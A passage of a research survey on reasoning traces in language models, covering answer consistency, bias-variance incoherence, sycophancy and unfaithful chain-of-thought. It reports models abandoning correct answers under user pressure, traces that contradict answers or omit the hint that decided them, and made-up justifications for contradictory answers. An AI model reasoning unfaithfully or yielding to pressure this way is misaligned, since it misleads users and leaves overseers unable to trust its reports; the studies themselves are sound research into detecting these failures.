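- One model answers with and without a trace. This shows what writing the trace contributes, in a model that its developers have already trained to reason.
- One model writes longer or shorter traces. The meaning of the result depends on why the length varies: the question may be hard, a run may happen to take a longer route, or the researchers may have set a larger budget.
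- A model answers before and after reasoning training. Only this comparison isolates the training, and none of the studies below makes it for consistency.

### Qwen3 with reasoning on and off

Faghih and colleagues tested all six Qwen3 models with and without reasoning, again using deterministic decoding. The table shows the mismatch rate without reasoning, then with it.

| Qwen3 model | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 | SimpleQA |
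|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 21.9% → 20.0% | 17.7% → 12.5% | 23.3% → 11.5% | 9.1% → 28.4% |
| 1.7B | 23.1% → 17.7% | 11.4% → 7.2% | 11.9% → 1.6% | 21.8% → 13.7% |
| 4B | 19.0% → 10.9% | 5.7% → 3.8% | 7.3% → 3.0% | 20.3% → 18.8% |
| 8B | 15.7% → 8.0% | 4.8% → 2.8% | 8.4% → 2.2% | 16.3% → 20.2% |
| 14B | 11.7% → 9.9% | 3.3% → 3.1% | 5.6% → 2.9% | 16.3% → 19.2% |
| 32B | 13.7% → 9.5% | 4.1% → 3.1% | 6.2% → 2.1% | 15.0% → 20.5% |

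Reasoning reduced mismatch at every size on three of the datasets, but increased it at four of the six sizes on SimpleQA. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, and reasoning can't supply a fact that the model lacks. Accuracy there stayed below 4% with reasoning on, but the models' rates of declining to answer changed. The 0.6B model's rate fell from 90% to 38%, while the 14B model's rose from 25% to 60%. With reasoning, the 32B model's responses were split almost evenly between wrong answers and refusals to guess, so its grade could easily change.

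On the other datasets, reasoning also improved accuracy, sometimes by a lot. Qwen3-8B rose from 47% to 73% on TruthfulQA, and Qwen3-0.6B from 63% to 84% on GSM8K. The share of variation due to wording, a control that Srikanth and colleagues developed, helps separate changes in consistency from changes in accuracy. On GSM8K, this share, calculated from the published figures, was between 0.43 and 0.49 with reasoning, about the same as without it, so consistency on these problems improved about as much as the gain in accuracy would predict.

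The TruthfulQA results suggest a further benefit. With the same calculation extended to the benchmark's three grades, the share due to wording fell at the five smaller sizes, for example from 0.35 to 0.21 at 4B, but was 0.24 in both modes at 32B. The 32B model still became much more reliable, answering 70% of the questions correctly in every wording, up from 44%.

The two modes were not scored on exactly the same questions. For the 32B model, the TruthfulQA results cover 388 questions without reasoning and only 275 with it. If the questions missing from the reasoning results were mostly difficult or ambiguous, reasoning would look more helpful than it is.

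Factual accuracy can't explain every gain from reasoning, because reasoning also raised the pass rates of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini in the preference test by Ajayi and colleagues. More one-sided choices could account for part of that rise.

### Moral judgements in five newer models

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared five models with and without reasoning: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. The paraphrase test used ten moral scenarios, each worded two ways. In both modes, every model gave the same verdict on both wordings for nine or ten of the ten scenarios. Claude and DeepSeek were each consistent on one fewer scenario with reasoning, and the other three models didn't change. With only ten scenarios, the uncertainty on each rate is roughly 20 percentage points either way, so these differences are not evidence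 of a trend.

Madur also ran 100 scenarios three times in each mode and compared the majority verdicts. These differed between modes on 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen3.5. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs, because the three runs within a single mode disagreed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios.

The modes also differ across models. In thinking mode, Claude averaged 33 reasoning tokens and Qwen3.5 averaged 2,639. Gemini's "instant" mode still allowed minimal reasoning. But the amount of reasoning doesn't fully explain how many verdicts changed, since GPT-5.5 changed more verdicts than Gemini with far fewer tokens (84 against 532).

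Another test varied a personal detail in each scenario, such as someone's nationality or age. DeepSeek gave inconsistent verdicts on three of ten scenarios without reasoning and one with it, and GPT-5.5's count fell from two to one. Reasoning may help a model disregard such details, but these differences are only one or two scenarios per model.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

A language model can give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, an inconsistency that deterministic decoding hides. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's error comes from this variation and how much comes from making the same mistake each time.

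Let y be the correct answer, written as a list with 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Let f be the list of probabilities that the model gives in one run, and f̄ the average of these lists over all runs. One version of the split uses squared distances:

average of |y − f|² = |y − f̄|² + average of |f − f̄|²

The left side is the error. The first term on the right is the squared bias, which measures how far the model's average answer is from the truth. The second is the variance, which measures how much individual runs differ from that average. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by error.

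The table shows this calculation for a question whose correct answer is A. The model answers either A or B in every run.

| Answers across runs | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| A 10%, B 90% | 1.80 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 10% |
| A 50%, B 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The second and fourth models' answers vary equally from run to run, but the second model's incoherence is 10% and the fourth's is 90%. The fourth model is usually right, so almost all of its small error comes from occasionally giving a different answer. In this two-answer case, incoherence always equals accuracy. A high incoherence score therefore shows that a model's errors are unstable, but its answers may still be stable.

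### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, with at least 30 runs per question. Their main multiple-choice results use a version of the split based on log-probabilities, but the squared-distance version gave the same pattern. On GPQA and MMLU they also varied the solved examples in the prompt, using ten sets with three runs each, so some of the variance on these benchmarks comes from changes in the prompt as well as from random sampling.

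They first sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them. Incoherence rose with length, even though accuracy was lower on the questions with longer reasoning, which in the two-answer example would have reduced incoherence. Bias and variance both increased with length, but variance increased faster, so the rise in incoherence was not just an effect of the ratio, and the models' answers differed more between runs.

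Similarly, when the models answered questions about AI safety in their own words, their answers generally varied more on questions that produced longer reasoning. In one multiple-choice example about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every run. The researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the dataset.

Harder questions could explain all of this, since they require more reasoning and leave a model less certain. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the runs for each question at the median length. The longer runs had much higher incoherence but similar accuracy.

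That still doesn't show that longer reasoning makes answers less stable. A run may be long because the model ran into an ambiguity or tried an approach that failed, and the same difficulty could lead it to different answers. When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This tests cause better because the researchers set the budget. It suggests that an unusually long trace is mainly a sign that the answer was already unstable.

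A larger reasoning budget might help by giving the model room to correct itself. When Hägele and colleagues averaged the answers from E runs of o4-mini on GPQA, the variance fell by a factor of about E and the bias stayed the same, as theory predicts. A single trace that tries several approaches and compares them might have a similar effect.

However, they found little sign of this in the text of the traces. They counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait", which often introduces a second thought. On GPQA, how often the word appeared had no clear relation to incoherence, and on MMLU, incoherence was higher when the word appeared more often. Second thoughts, like length, may be a sign of difficulty, so these results don't show that checking is useless.

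In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Variation built up and incoherence rose as the networks took more steps. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so the networks learned to aim for the lowest point before they learned to reach it reliably. These networks produced only numbers, so the result illustrates a possible mechanism but doesn't show that reasoning in words works the same way.

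### Model size and the dispute over incoherence

Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long Qwen3-32B reasoned about them, then compared the Qwen3 sizes within each group. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Incoherence fell with model size on the easiest questions, but stayed level or rose on the hardest, although the rise was noisy. It also rose with size on the hardest MMLU questions for Gemma 3, but not for Llama 3.

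Larger models' answers to the hardest group of questions varied less, but variance fell more slowly with size than bias did, so it made up a larger share of the remaining error. Reasoning length was a much better predictor of incoherence than model size.

Hägele and colleagues conclude more broadly that when highly capable AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail unpredictably rather than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM objects that the ratio can't support this conclusion. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent even though it almost never errs, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

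Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that mostly inconsistent errors would still be reassuring, because any unintended goal would then differ between runs or over time. But the measure can't distinguish a model that is inconsistent in most of what it does from one that is inconsistent only in its rare mistakes. The variance itself is more informative about the stability of answers than the share of error it accounts for.

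*Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, also on LessWrong, argues that the experimental results fit other conclusions too. It focuses on the main comparison, which groups questions by reasoning length. That comparison is indeed weak evidence about cause. Splitting at the median length removes differences in difficulty between questions, but larger reasoning budgets gave a conflicting result, so it is doubtful that longer reasoning makes models inconsistent.

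### Shortening or skipping the reasoning

If long reasoning did make answers unstable, cutting it short should help. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, found the opposite. Their benchmark, ICBench, contains competition mathematics, harmful requests, and questions that compare a model's stated opinions with the actions it would choose. It tests two kinds of change in a model's answers:

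- In one part, the setting changes. A model might get the same problem with and without answer options, or hear that the user has a free or a paid account.
- In the other, the researchers add a misleading cue to a maths question. Examples include a user's claim to be "pretty sure" of an answer, a statement that most people chose it, or three solved examples that all have the same letter as their answer.

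Yang and colleagues corrected for the variation that occurs without any change to the prompt. If p₀ is the rate at which two ordinary runs disagree, and p is the rate at which an altered run disagrees with an ordinary one, their score for a single question is:

score = (p − p₀) / (1 − p₀), or 0 if that is negative

For example, if ordinary runs disagree 20% of the time and altered runs disagree 36% of the time, the score is 0.20. The score removes the random variation that Hägele and colleagues measured, leaving the part due to the setting or cue.

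Shortening the reasoning of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B increased inconsistency in every setting and with every cue. This happened both when the reasoning was skipped by inserting the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." and when the model was told to solve the problem within a given number of tokens. Skipping the reasoning almost doubled the effect of the cues.

The token limit reduced reasoning from 78% to 33% of the response for Qwen3-8B and from 83% to 37% for Qwen3-4B. Without reasoning, the 8B model was less consistent than the 4B model, although larger models were generally more consistent when reasoning normally. Yang and colleagues suggest that, with little reasoning, the stronger model relied more on cues and shallow patterns.

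Greater accuracy could also explain much of the benefit of reasoning here. These are hard maths problems, and a model that cannot work through them may favour one answer only slightly, so a weak cue can change it. The score corrects for random variation but not for accuracy. The inserted sentence is also an unusual way to stop a model from reasoning, and the models might have done better in Qwen3's own non-reasoning mode.

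These results are compatible with those on reasoning budgets. In both studies, allowing or asking models to reason more usually made them more consistent, while traces that grew long without such an instruction were associated with less consistent answers. Asking a model to be brief may therefore make its answers somewhat less stable, but an unusually long trace is a reason to ask the question again.

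### When a user objects

SYCON-Bench tests whether a model keeps an answer it has already given, which ICBench doesn't do because its user hints come with the question. Hong and colleagues found that reasoning models generally resisted the user better than ordinary instruction-tuned models on SYCON-Bench, but often failed when they set out a logical argument without addressing the user's underlying belief. Because the study compared different models, it can't show whether the written reasoning made the difference.

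The advantage also does not last through a long conversation with a persistent user. In the 25-turn tests by Tang and colleagues, even models from developers that train for extended reasoning eventually gave up most of their correct answers. These tests also compared different models, rather than the same model with and without a reasoning trace.

After a user objects, a reasoning trace could make a model more or less likely to keep its answer. The model might solve the problem again, reach the same answer and explain why the user is wrong. Or it might assume from the objection that its answer contains an error, and reason toward that conclusion.

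Greater accuracy can make a model more resistant to objections even if it treats the user no differently. Suppose a model responds to every objection by solving the problem again from scratch, ignoring both the objection and its first answer. If it solves a problem 60% of the time without reasoning and 95% with it, it will drop a correct answer 40% of the time in the first case and 5% in the second. Reasoning should help more with mathematics, where the model can derive the answer again, than with an obscure fact that it can only recall.

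ICBench suggests that the written reasoning itself helps a model resist pressure, at least from hints that come with a question, because the model's weights stay the same when the researchers skip the trace. The evidence on training is weaker. In the Olmo 3 experiments by Blank and colleagues, the last stage of reinforcement learning barely changed capitulation, but that stage used responses without long traces, so the result is little evidence about training for extended reasoning.

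Researchers could use the Olmo 3 Think checkpoints to separate these explanations. They could object to answers from checkpoints saved before and after reinforcement learning, both with reasoning traces and with traces suppressed. They would need to compare questions that each version solves about equally often, since otherwise a more accurate model would look more resistant even if the user's objection influenced it just as much.

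## Reasoning traces that do not match their conclusions

A model's reasoning trace may support a different answer from the one the model gives, or leave out what determined that answer. Traces for two related questions may also justify incompatible answers. Rewarding correct final answers does little to prevent these failures and sometimes makes them worse. But the failures also occur in models without reasoning training, and models with it usually justify fewer contradictory answers.

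### Three kinds of failure

- The trace supports one answer and the model gives another. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, describe a model that had to say whether a traffic cone or a trailer was closer to the camera. Its trace concluded that the trailer was closer, but its final answer was the cone, which was correct.
- The model defends incompatible answers to paired questions. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When they reversed the question, it often answered no again, this time arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents.
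- The trace omits the cue that decided the answer. Suppose a prompt adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and the model switches from A to B. Its trace then argues for B without mentioning the professor.

Researchers can detect incompatible answers and cues that the reasoning omits only by comparing the responses to two prompts, such as a question and its reverse, or the same question with and without the cue.

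### How a reward for the answer credits faulty reasoning

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method of reasoning training, generates several responses to the same question and compares their rewards. Each response gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes the tokens of a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The table applies this to four possible responses to the traffic cone question, with a reward of 1 for the correct answer.

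| Trace supports | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | Cone | 1 | +1 |
| Trailer | Cone | 1 | +1 |
| Cone | Trailer | 0 | −1 |
| Trailer | Trailer | 0 | −1 |

The response that answers "cone" after arguing for the trailer gets full credit. The one that answers "trailer" after arguing for the cone loses credit for its whole trace, even though only the last step was wrong.

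Both kinds of mismatch occur. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined Video-R1-7B, a model trained with GRPO to answer questions about videos. On the benchmark MMVU, 18.4% of its responses had sound reasoning but a wrong answer, and 2.5% had faulty reasoning but a correct answer. Cao and colleagues found the opposite in their own models, where the answer was correct more often than the trace when the two disagreed.

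### Consistency before and after GRPO

Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a model that can process images and video. Huang and colleagues took a version that had already had supervised training on written reasoning and trained it further with GRPO on about 9,200 examples, with and without an extra reward for consistency. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each final answer agreed with its reasoning trace. MathVista contains maths problems with images.

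| Training | MathVista consistency | MathVista accuracy | MMVU consistency | MMVU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 85.2% | 68.0% | 82.3% | 61.3% |
| Then GRPO | 81.3% | 70.4% | 79.7% | 60.8% |
| Then GRPO with consistency reward | 87.5% | 71.5% | 82.8% | 65.6% |

GRPO lowered consistency by 3.9 and 2.6 percentage points. Human experts who checked 50 responses per benchmark also found a decline, from 88% to 82% on MathVista and from 86% to 82% on MMVU. But these declines amount to only three and two responses, so they are weak confirmation.

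To calculate the consistency reward, the researchers shuffled the answer options, kept the original trace, and had the model answer again. The extra reward was 1 if both answers were correct, 0.9 if only one was, and 0.3 if the model gave the same wrong answer twice. This increased training time by about 24% and improved accuracy over plain GRPO on all five benchmarks. The gain was largest on MMVU, but the researchers also compared reward settings on that benchmark, so that gain may be somewhat overstated. Even the worst setting scored 62.9% on MMVU, above plain GRPO.

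As a measure of consistency, the shuffling test gives a different result for GRPO. On MMVU, the share of answers that stayed the same after the options were shuffled rose from 31.4% for the supervised model to 49.8% with plain GRPO. The supervised model scored low because its traces often ended with a phrase such as "thus the answer is (C)", and after shuffling, C labelled a different option. A model that answered C again was following its trace, but the test counted this as inconsistent. The judged rates are therefore better evidence about contradictions between traces and answers.

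### What a consistency reward costs

Cao and colleagues used GRPO to train four Qwen models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on spatial questions, maths and visual puzzles. They used GPT-5 to identify the conclusion of each reasoning trace and compare it with the final answer. A response counted as inconsistent if the two differed or if the trace reached no conclusion. Across about 719,000 responses from the early, middle and late stages of GRPO, inconsistency persisted and often increased. They did not report rates from before GRPO, so their results don't show how much of the inconsistency GRPO introduced.

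The CORA method adds a consistency reward from a small classifier trained on GPT-5's judgements. The table compares plain GRPO with CORA and with a simpler variant that just adds the consistency reward to the reward for correct answers. All results are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Benchmark | Inconsistent: GRPO | CORA | Simple sum | Accuracy: GRPO | CORA | Simple sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench | 8.1% | 7.4% | 1.2% | 77.8% | 78.2% | 76.1% |
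| MathVista | 9.9% | 6.5% | 0.5% | 67.9% | 69.3% | 68.1% |
| PuzzleVQA | 16.3% | 3.4% | 0.6% | 76.1% | 76.6% | 75.3% |
| AlgoPuzzleVQA | 12.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 31.3% | 31.8% | 30.8% |

The table leaves out a fifth benchmark, MathVision, because the paper gives two conflicting rates for GRPO, 15.8% and 60.7%, without explaining the difference.

CORA reduced inconsistency without lowering accuracy on these benchmarks. Simply adding the two rewards usually reduced inconsistency further, but was less accurate than plain GRPO on three of the four benchmarks. This is probably due to how GRPO rescales rewards. Suppose all four responses to a question are correct, and their consistency scores are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. The total rewards differ by only 0.1, but dividing by the standard deviation produces advantages of +1 and −1, the same size as those for correct and incorrect answers in the earlier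 example. CORA rescales the two rewards separately, then gives consistency at most half the weight of correctness for this model.

The choice of judge also affects how much accuracy the model loses. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the consistency reward instead of the classifier, inconsistency on CVBench fell to 6.0%, but accuracy also fell, to 75.3%. Consistent but wrong responses made up 22.1% of the total, compared with 19.0% under CORA. A model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate by changing its answer to match a mistaken trace.

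Across all four models and five benchmarks, CORA reduced inconsistency in 17 of 20 cases and improved accuracy in 15. Results for smaller models were less regular. For the 2-billion-parameter model on PuzzleVQA, GPT-5 judged every response inconsistent after GRPO and 99.9% of responses inconsistent after CORA, though accuracy rose from 51% to 63%. Cao and colleagues suggest that small models' traces may contain too little reasoning for a consistency reward to help.

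### Traces that make no difference to the answer

Models that misread an image may have problems that text models don't. Evidence from text-only tasks comes from Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, including logic puzzles, geometry and matrix operations, with rewards only for correct answers. They then measured two properties of its traces:

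- Causal importance is how much the answer depends on the trace. The researchers cut off the trace after each token, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its eventual answer with the probability after the full trace. If that probability is already 90% before any reasoning and 95% at the end, the trace has contributed little.
- Sufficiency is whether the trace is clear enough to lead someone else to an answer. GPT-4o-mini answered once from the trace alone and once from the trace and the question, after the researchers had removed the model's stated answer from the trace. If the two answers matched, the trace was sufficient.

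The causal importance of the reasoning traces fell on 19 of the 40 tasks during training, and their sufficiency fell on 17. On the tasks where both ended up low, the model was on average about 5 percentage points more accurate when trained to answer directly, without a trace. On the other tasks, reasoning improved accuracy by 18 points. The model had evidently learned some tasks without needing to reason in writing, so rewarding correct answers did little to encourage useful traces.

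Neither measure detects contradictions, because a trace with no effect on the answer can still agree with it, and a sufficient trace can lead the reader to a different answer from the model's. The results do support the broader point that better answers need not come with better reasoning. As in the image studies, an additional reward helped. Rewarding either property generally improved both and left accuracy about the same.

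Earlier work used similar tests to study the effect of model size. A trace is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut traces off after each sentence to see whether the answer was already settled. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024), that research also found that faithfulness, by one measure, rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. But the finding came from a single family of models, and models scored lower on this measure when they gave the same answer without the trace. Large models can solve easy questions without a trace, so they would score lower even if their traces were faithful.

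### Opposite questions with the same answer

Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether models use their reasoning to justify contradictory answers. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", about properties such as the length of books, the release dates of films and the location of towns. They asked each model to answer every question ten times, reasoning step by step.

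A pair counted as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points across all questions of that type. The question it did worse on had to be the one whose correct answer went against that lean. For example, if a model answers no too often when asked whether one place is farther south than another, a pair counts only if the model does worse on the question whose correct answer is yes.

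These are the published rates for ten of the configurations they tested:

| Model | Kind of model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary assistant | 13.49% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Ordinary assistant | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Ordinary assistant | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Base model | 3.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Ordinary assistant | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Extended reasoning off | 1.84% |
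| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Ordinary assistant | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning model | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning model | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1,024-token budget | Extended reasoning on | 0.04% |

Accuracy does not fully explain these differences, because the two Claude Sonnet versions without extended reasoning were about equally accurate but had unfaithful pair rates of 1.84% and 0.45%. Declining to answer explains some of the differences. With a budget of 1,024 reasoning tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to give a clear answer at least once on 27.1% of the questions. With 64,000 tokens, that share fell to 6.5%, and the rate of unfaithful pairs was slightly higher. Some of the longer traces contained made-up reasons for answering yes or no where the shorter traces gave no clear answer.

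The lowest rates are also uncertain because Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the pairs were still ambiguous after filtering, which is more than the share of unfaithful pairs in the reasoning models. Earlier versions of the dataset, with weaker filters, produced rates of 3.2% to 19.6%.

The researchers think a model first leans towards yes or no, then builds an argument for that answer. They found signs of this in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began. But the wording of a question might also affect which facts a model recalls. In about half of the typical model's unfaithful pairs, only the facts changed, such as the release date given for the same film. Either explanation could account for this. In another 18%, the argument changed but the facts stayed the same, which is harder to explain by recall.

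Differences in recall are hard to rule out as an explanation for the remaining cases because of how the test selects pairs. If different wordings led a model to recall different facts at random, some of the resulting errors would still match the model's general tendency, and the test counts only those. On average, 76% of the unfaithful pairs remained unfaithful when the researchers collected many more responses, but this would also happen if wording had a stable effect on recall.

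In a few pairs, the model gave the same reasoning for both questions but failed to reverse its answer. This is a text-only version of the mismatch in the image studies.

### Cues that the trace leaves out

Researchers usually test whether a model leaves cues out of its written reasoning by giving it a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. According to Arcuschin and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could change their answers because of such prompts without revealing the reason. Chen and colleagues ran this kind of test on reasoning models in 2025 and found that these models also often omitted the hint.

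In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) repeated the test on three ordinary instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The hint was a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata, or black squares marking an option. In every combination of model, hint and dataset, at least 80% of the responses that switched to the suggested answer did not mention the hint.

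Two studies of newer open reasoning models separated the trace from the text of the final response. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced the answer:

| Where the response mentions the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and final response | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Final response only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

About 88% of the traces referred to the hint, but only a third of the final responses did. *Lie to Me* (2026) found a similar gap. The gap was smallest for Qwen3.5-27B, which mentioned hints in 99.3% of traces and 79.9% of final responses, and DeepSeek-R1, which mentioned them in 95.5% and 72.5%. Someone who reads only the final response will therefore often miss a hint that the trace mentions.

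Both studies used keyword searches, which can overstate disclosure. A trace might include a mention of the professor in a check of the result, but no acknowledgment that the professor's opinion changed the answer. For this reason, Zaman and Srivastava used a language model as the judge, although its judgments matched their own annotations only 80% of the time. The large difference between their results and the newer ones may therefore come from the counting methods as well as the models.

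Models also tend not to report the influence of their own traces. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes inserting sentences such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into a trace. The insertions reliably changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations seldom mentioned them. Even Qwen3-235B, which mentioned plausible insertions more often, mentioned only 17.9% of the extreme ones.

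The strength of a model's initial preference for an answer may affect which problem appears. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that unfaithful traces were more common when this preference was weak. When it was strong, the model more often gave the same answer with and without a trace. This fits the earlier results on margin, and the model may not need reasoning to reach an answer it strongly prefers.

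### Whether omission counts as unfaithfulness

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a reasoning trace that leaves out a hint is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. A network's computation is spread over many parts, and a short text can describe only some of it. They support this with three kinds of evidence.

One test replaced each trace that omitted the hint with three dots. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one, so these traces had affected the answer even though they omitted the hint. A second method, which removed individual reasoning steps from what the model had learned, also found many traces with at least one step that affected the answer.

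Next, they generated 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this chance reached nearly 90% at k = 16 for Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. Extra responses barely raised the chance for the metadata and black-square hints.

Finally, they traced the hint's effect on the answer and found that part of it passed through the written reasoning, even when the hint did not appear there. For example, a model told that a professor supports B could write only arguments for B.

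The result from repeated attempts is the least convincing of the three. If each response has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 mentions it is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. This shows that the model can mention the hint, but a user who reads one response will see no mention of it 87% of the time. The other two results are stronger because they show that an incomplete trace can contain reasoning that matters.

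Omission is also different from contradiction. A trace that gives reasons for B without mentioning the professor is consistent with its final answer, and every statement in it may be true. But a reader can't learn from it that the model would have chosen A without the professor's opinion. Finding that inconsistency requires comparing two such traces, one for A and one for B.

### When the reasoning changes along with the answer

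A trace can also match its answer because user pressure has changed both. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested five models on images of clocks, pathology slides, maths problems and scenes designed to elicit stereotypes. They kept the questions each model first answered correctly, then had the user assert a wrong answer in one of five ways, from a plain statement to a claim of authority. The assertion came either with the question or after the model's first answer. The table shows how often the model adopted the wrong answer, averaged over the five types of pressure.

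| Model | Assertion with the question | Assertion after the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 43.4% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.0% | 23.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.6% | 54.5% |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 36.9% | 10.8% |

All five models wrote a reasoning trace, so reasoning didn't reliably protect their answers. Each model faced only the questions it had first answered correctly, so the question sets differed and small differences between models mean little.

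A panel of language models also judged whether a model gave way to the user in each reasoning trace. The rates of giving way in traces and in answers differed by an average of only 1.4 percentage points when the user's assertion came with the question, and 0.8 when it came later. Models rarely gave way in one but not the other.

To test whether the changed reasoning caused the wrong answer, Islam and colleagues took questions on which a model had given way to all five types of pressure and replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure. They left the user's claim in the prompt and let the model write only the final answer. This corrected 79.2% of the answers to the maths problems, including almost all of Gemini's and Grok's and about half of GPT-5.4 Mini's. It corrected only 31.4% of the answers to the yes/no questions about pathology images.

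These results show that the answer to a maths problem usually follows the trace, even when the user objects, but not which part of the trace matters. If the restored reasoning ended by stating the correct answer, the model could have copied it without using the earlier steps. The trace had much less effect on answers about the pathology images, where the model often followed the user's claim instead of the restored reasoning.

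Rewarding a model when its reasoning trace matches its answer would not solve this problem, because the two already match here. It could reinforce the failure if training included user pressure but did not check whether the model's answers were correct.

### Whether reasoning training causes these failures

After supervised training alone, the model in Huang and colleagues' experiment gave answers that did not match its traces in 14.8% of responses on MathVista and 17.7% on MMVU. Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised these rates by only a few points. The supervised training had itself taught the model to write traces, so the mismatches did not necessarily come from pretraining.

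Contradictory answers to paired questions also occur in models without reasoning training. The Llama 3.1 base model gave them at a higher rate than Llama 3.3 Instruct, although the two come from different releases. Turning on extended reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduced the rate from 1.84% to 0.04%, partly because the model declined more questions. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, and neither do the Qwen3 comparisons with reasoning on and off.

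Arcuschin and colleagues found a similar difference in mathematics. They examined correct answers to problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult contest for university students, and looked for clearly illogical steps that the model presented as sound. In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single case for n = 2, then claimed that a "careful examination" had ruled out every larger n. Models with and without reasoning training took such shortcuts, but for each of three developers, the reasoning model took them less often. The reasoning models also solved more problems (172 of 215 for DeepSeek R1, compared with 81 for DeepSeek V3), so they may have needed fewer shortcuts to reach a correct answer.

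Long reasoning traces probably make it easier to see an influence that hints already had on models' answers. Ordinary models already followed hints without mentioning them, and the newer reasoning models mentioned hints in most of their traces. None of these comparisons tested the same model before and after reasoning training, so the difference could also come from the choice of models and hints.

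The clearest evidence that training can create a problem comes from Yu and colleagues, who measured the same model before and after reinforcement learning. The effect depended partly on the model's initial traces, as tasks that started with clear traces tended to end with them (rank correlation 0.62). On eight tasks where the traces had ended up almost useless, the researchers first trained the model on a few reasoning examples from o3-mini, without showing it the final answers. With 64 examples per setting, sufficiency reached about 0.65 after the same kind of reinforcement learning, compared with less than 0.1 without the examples. Accuracy on these tasks also improved.
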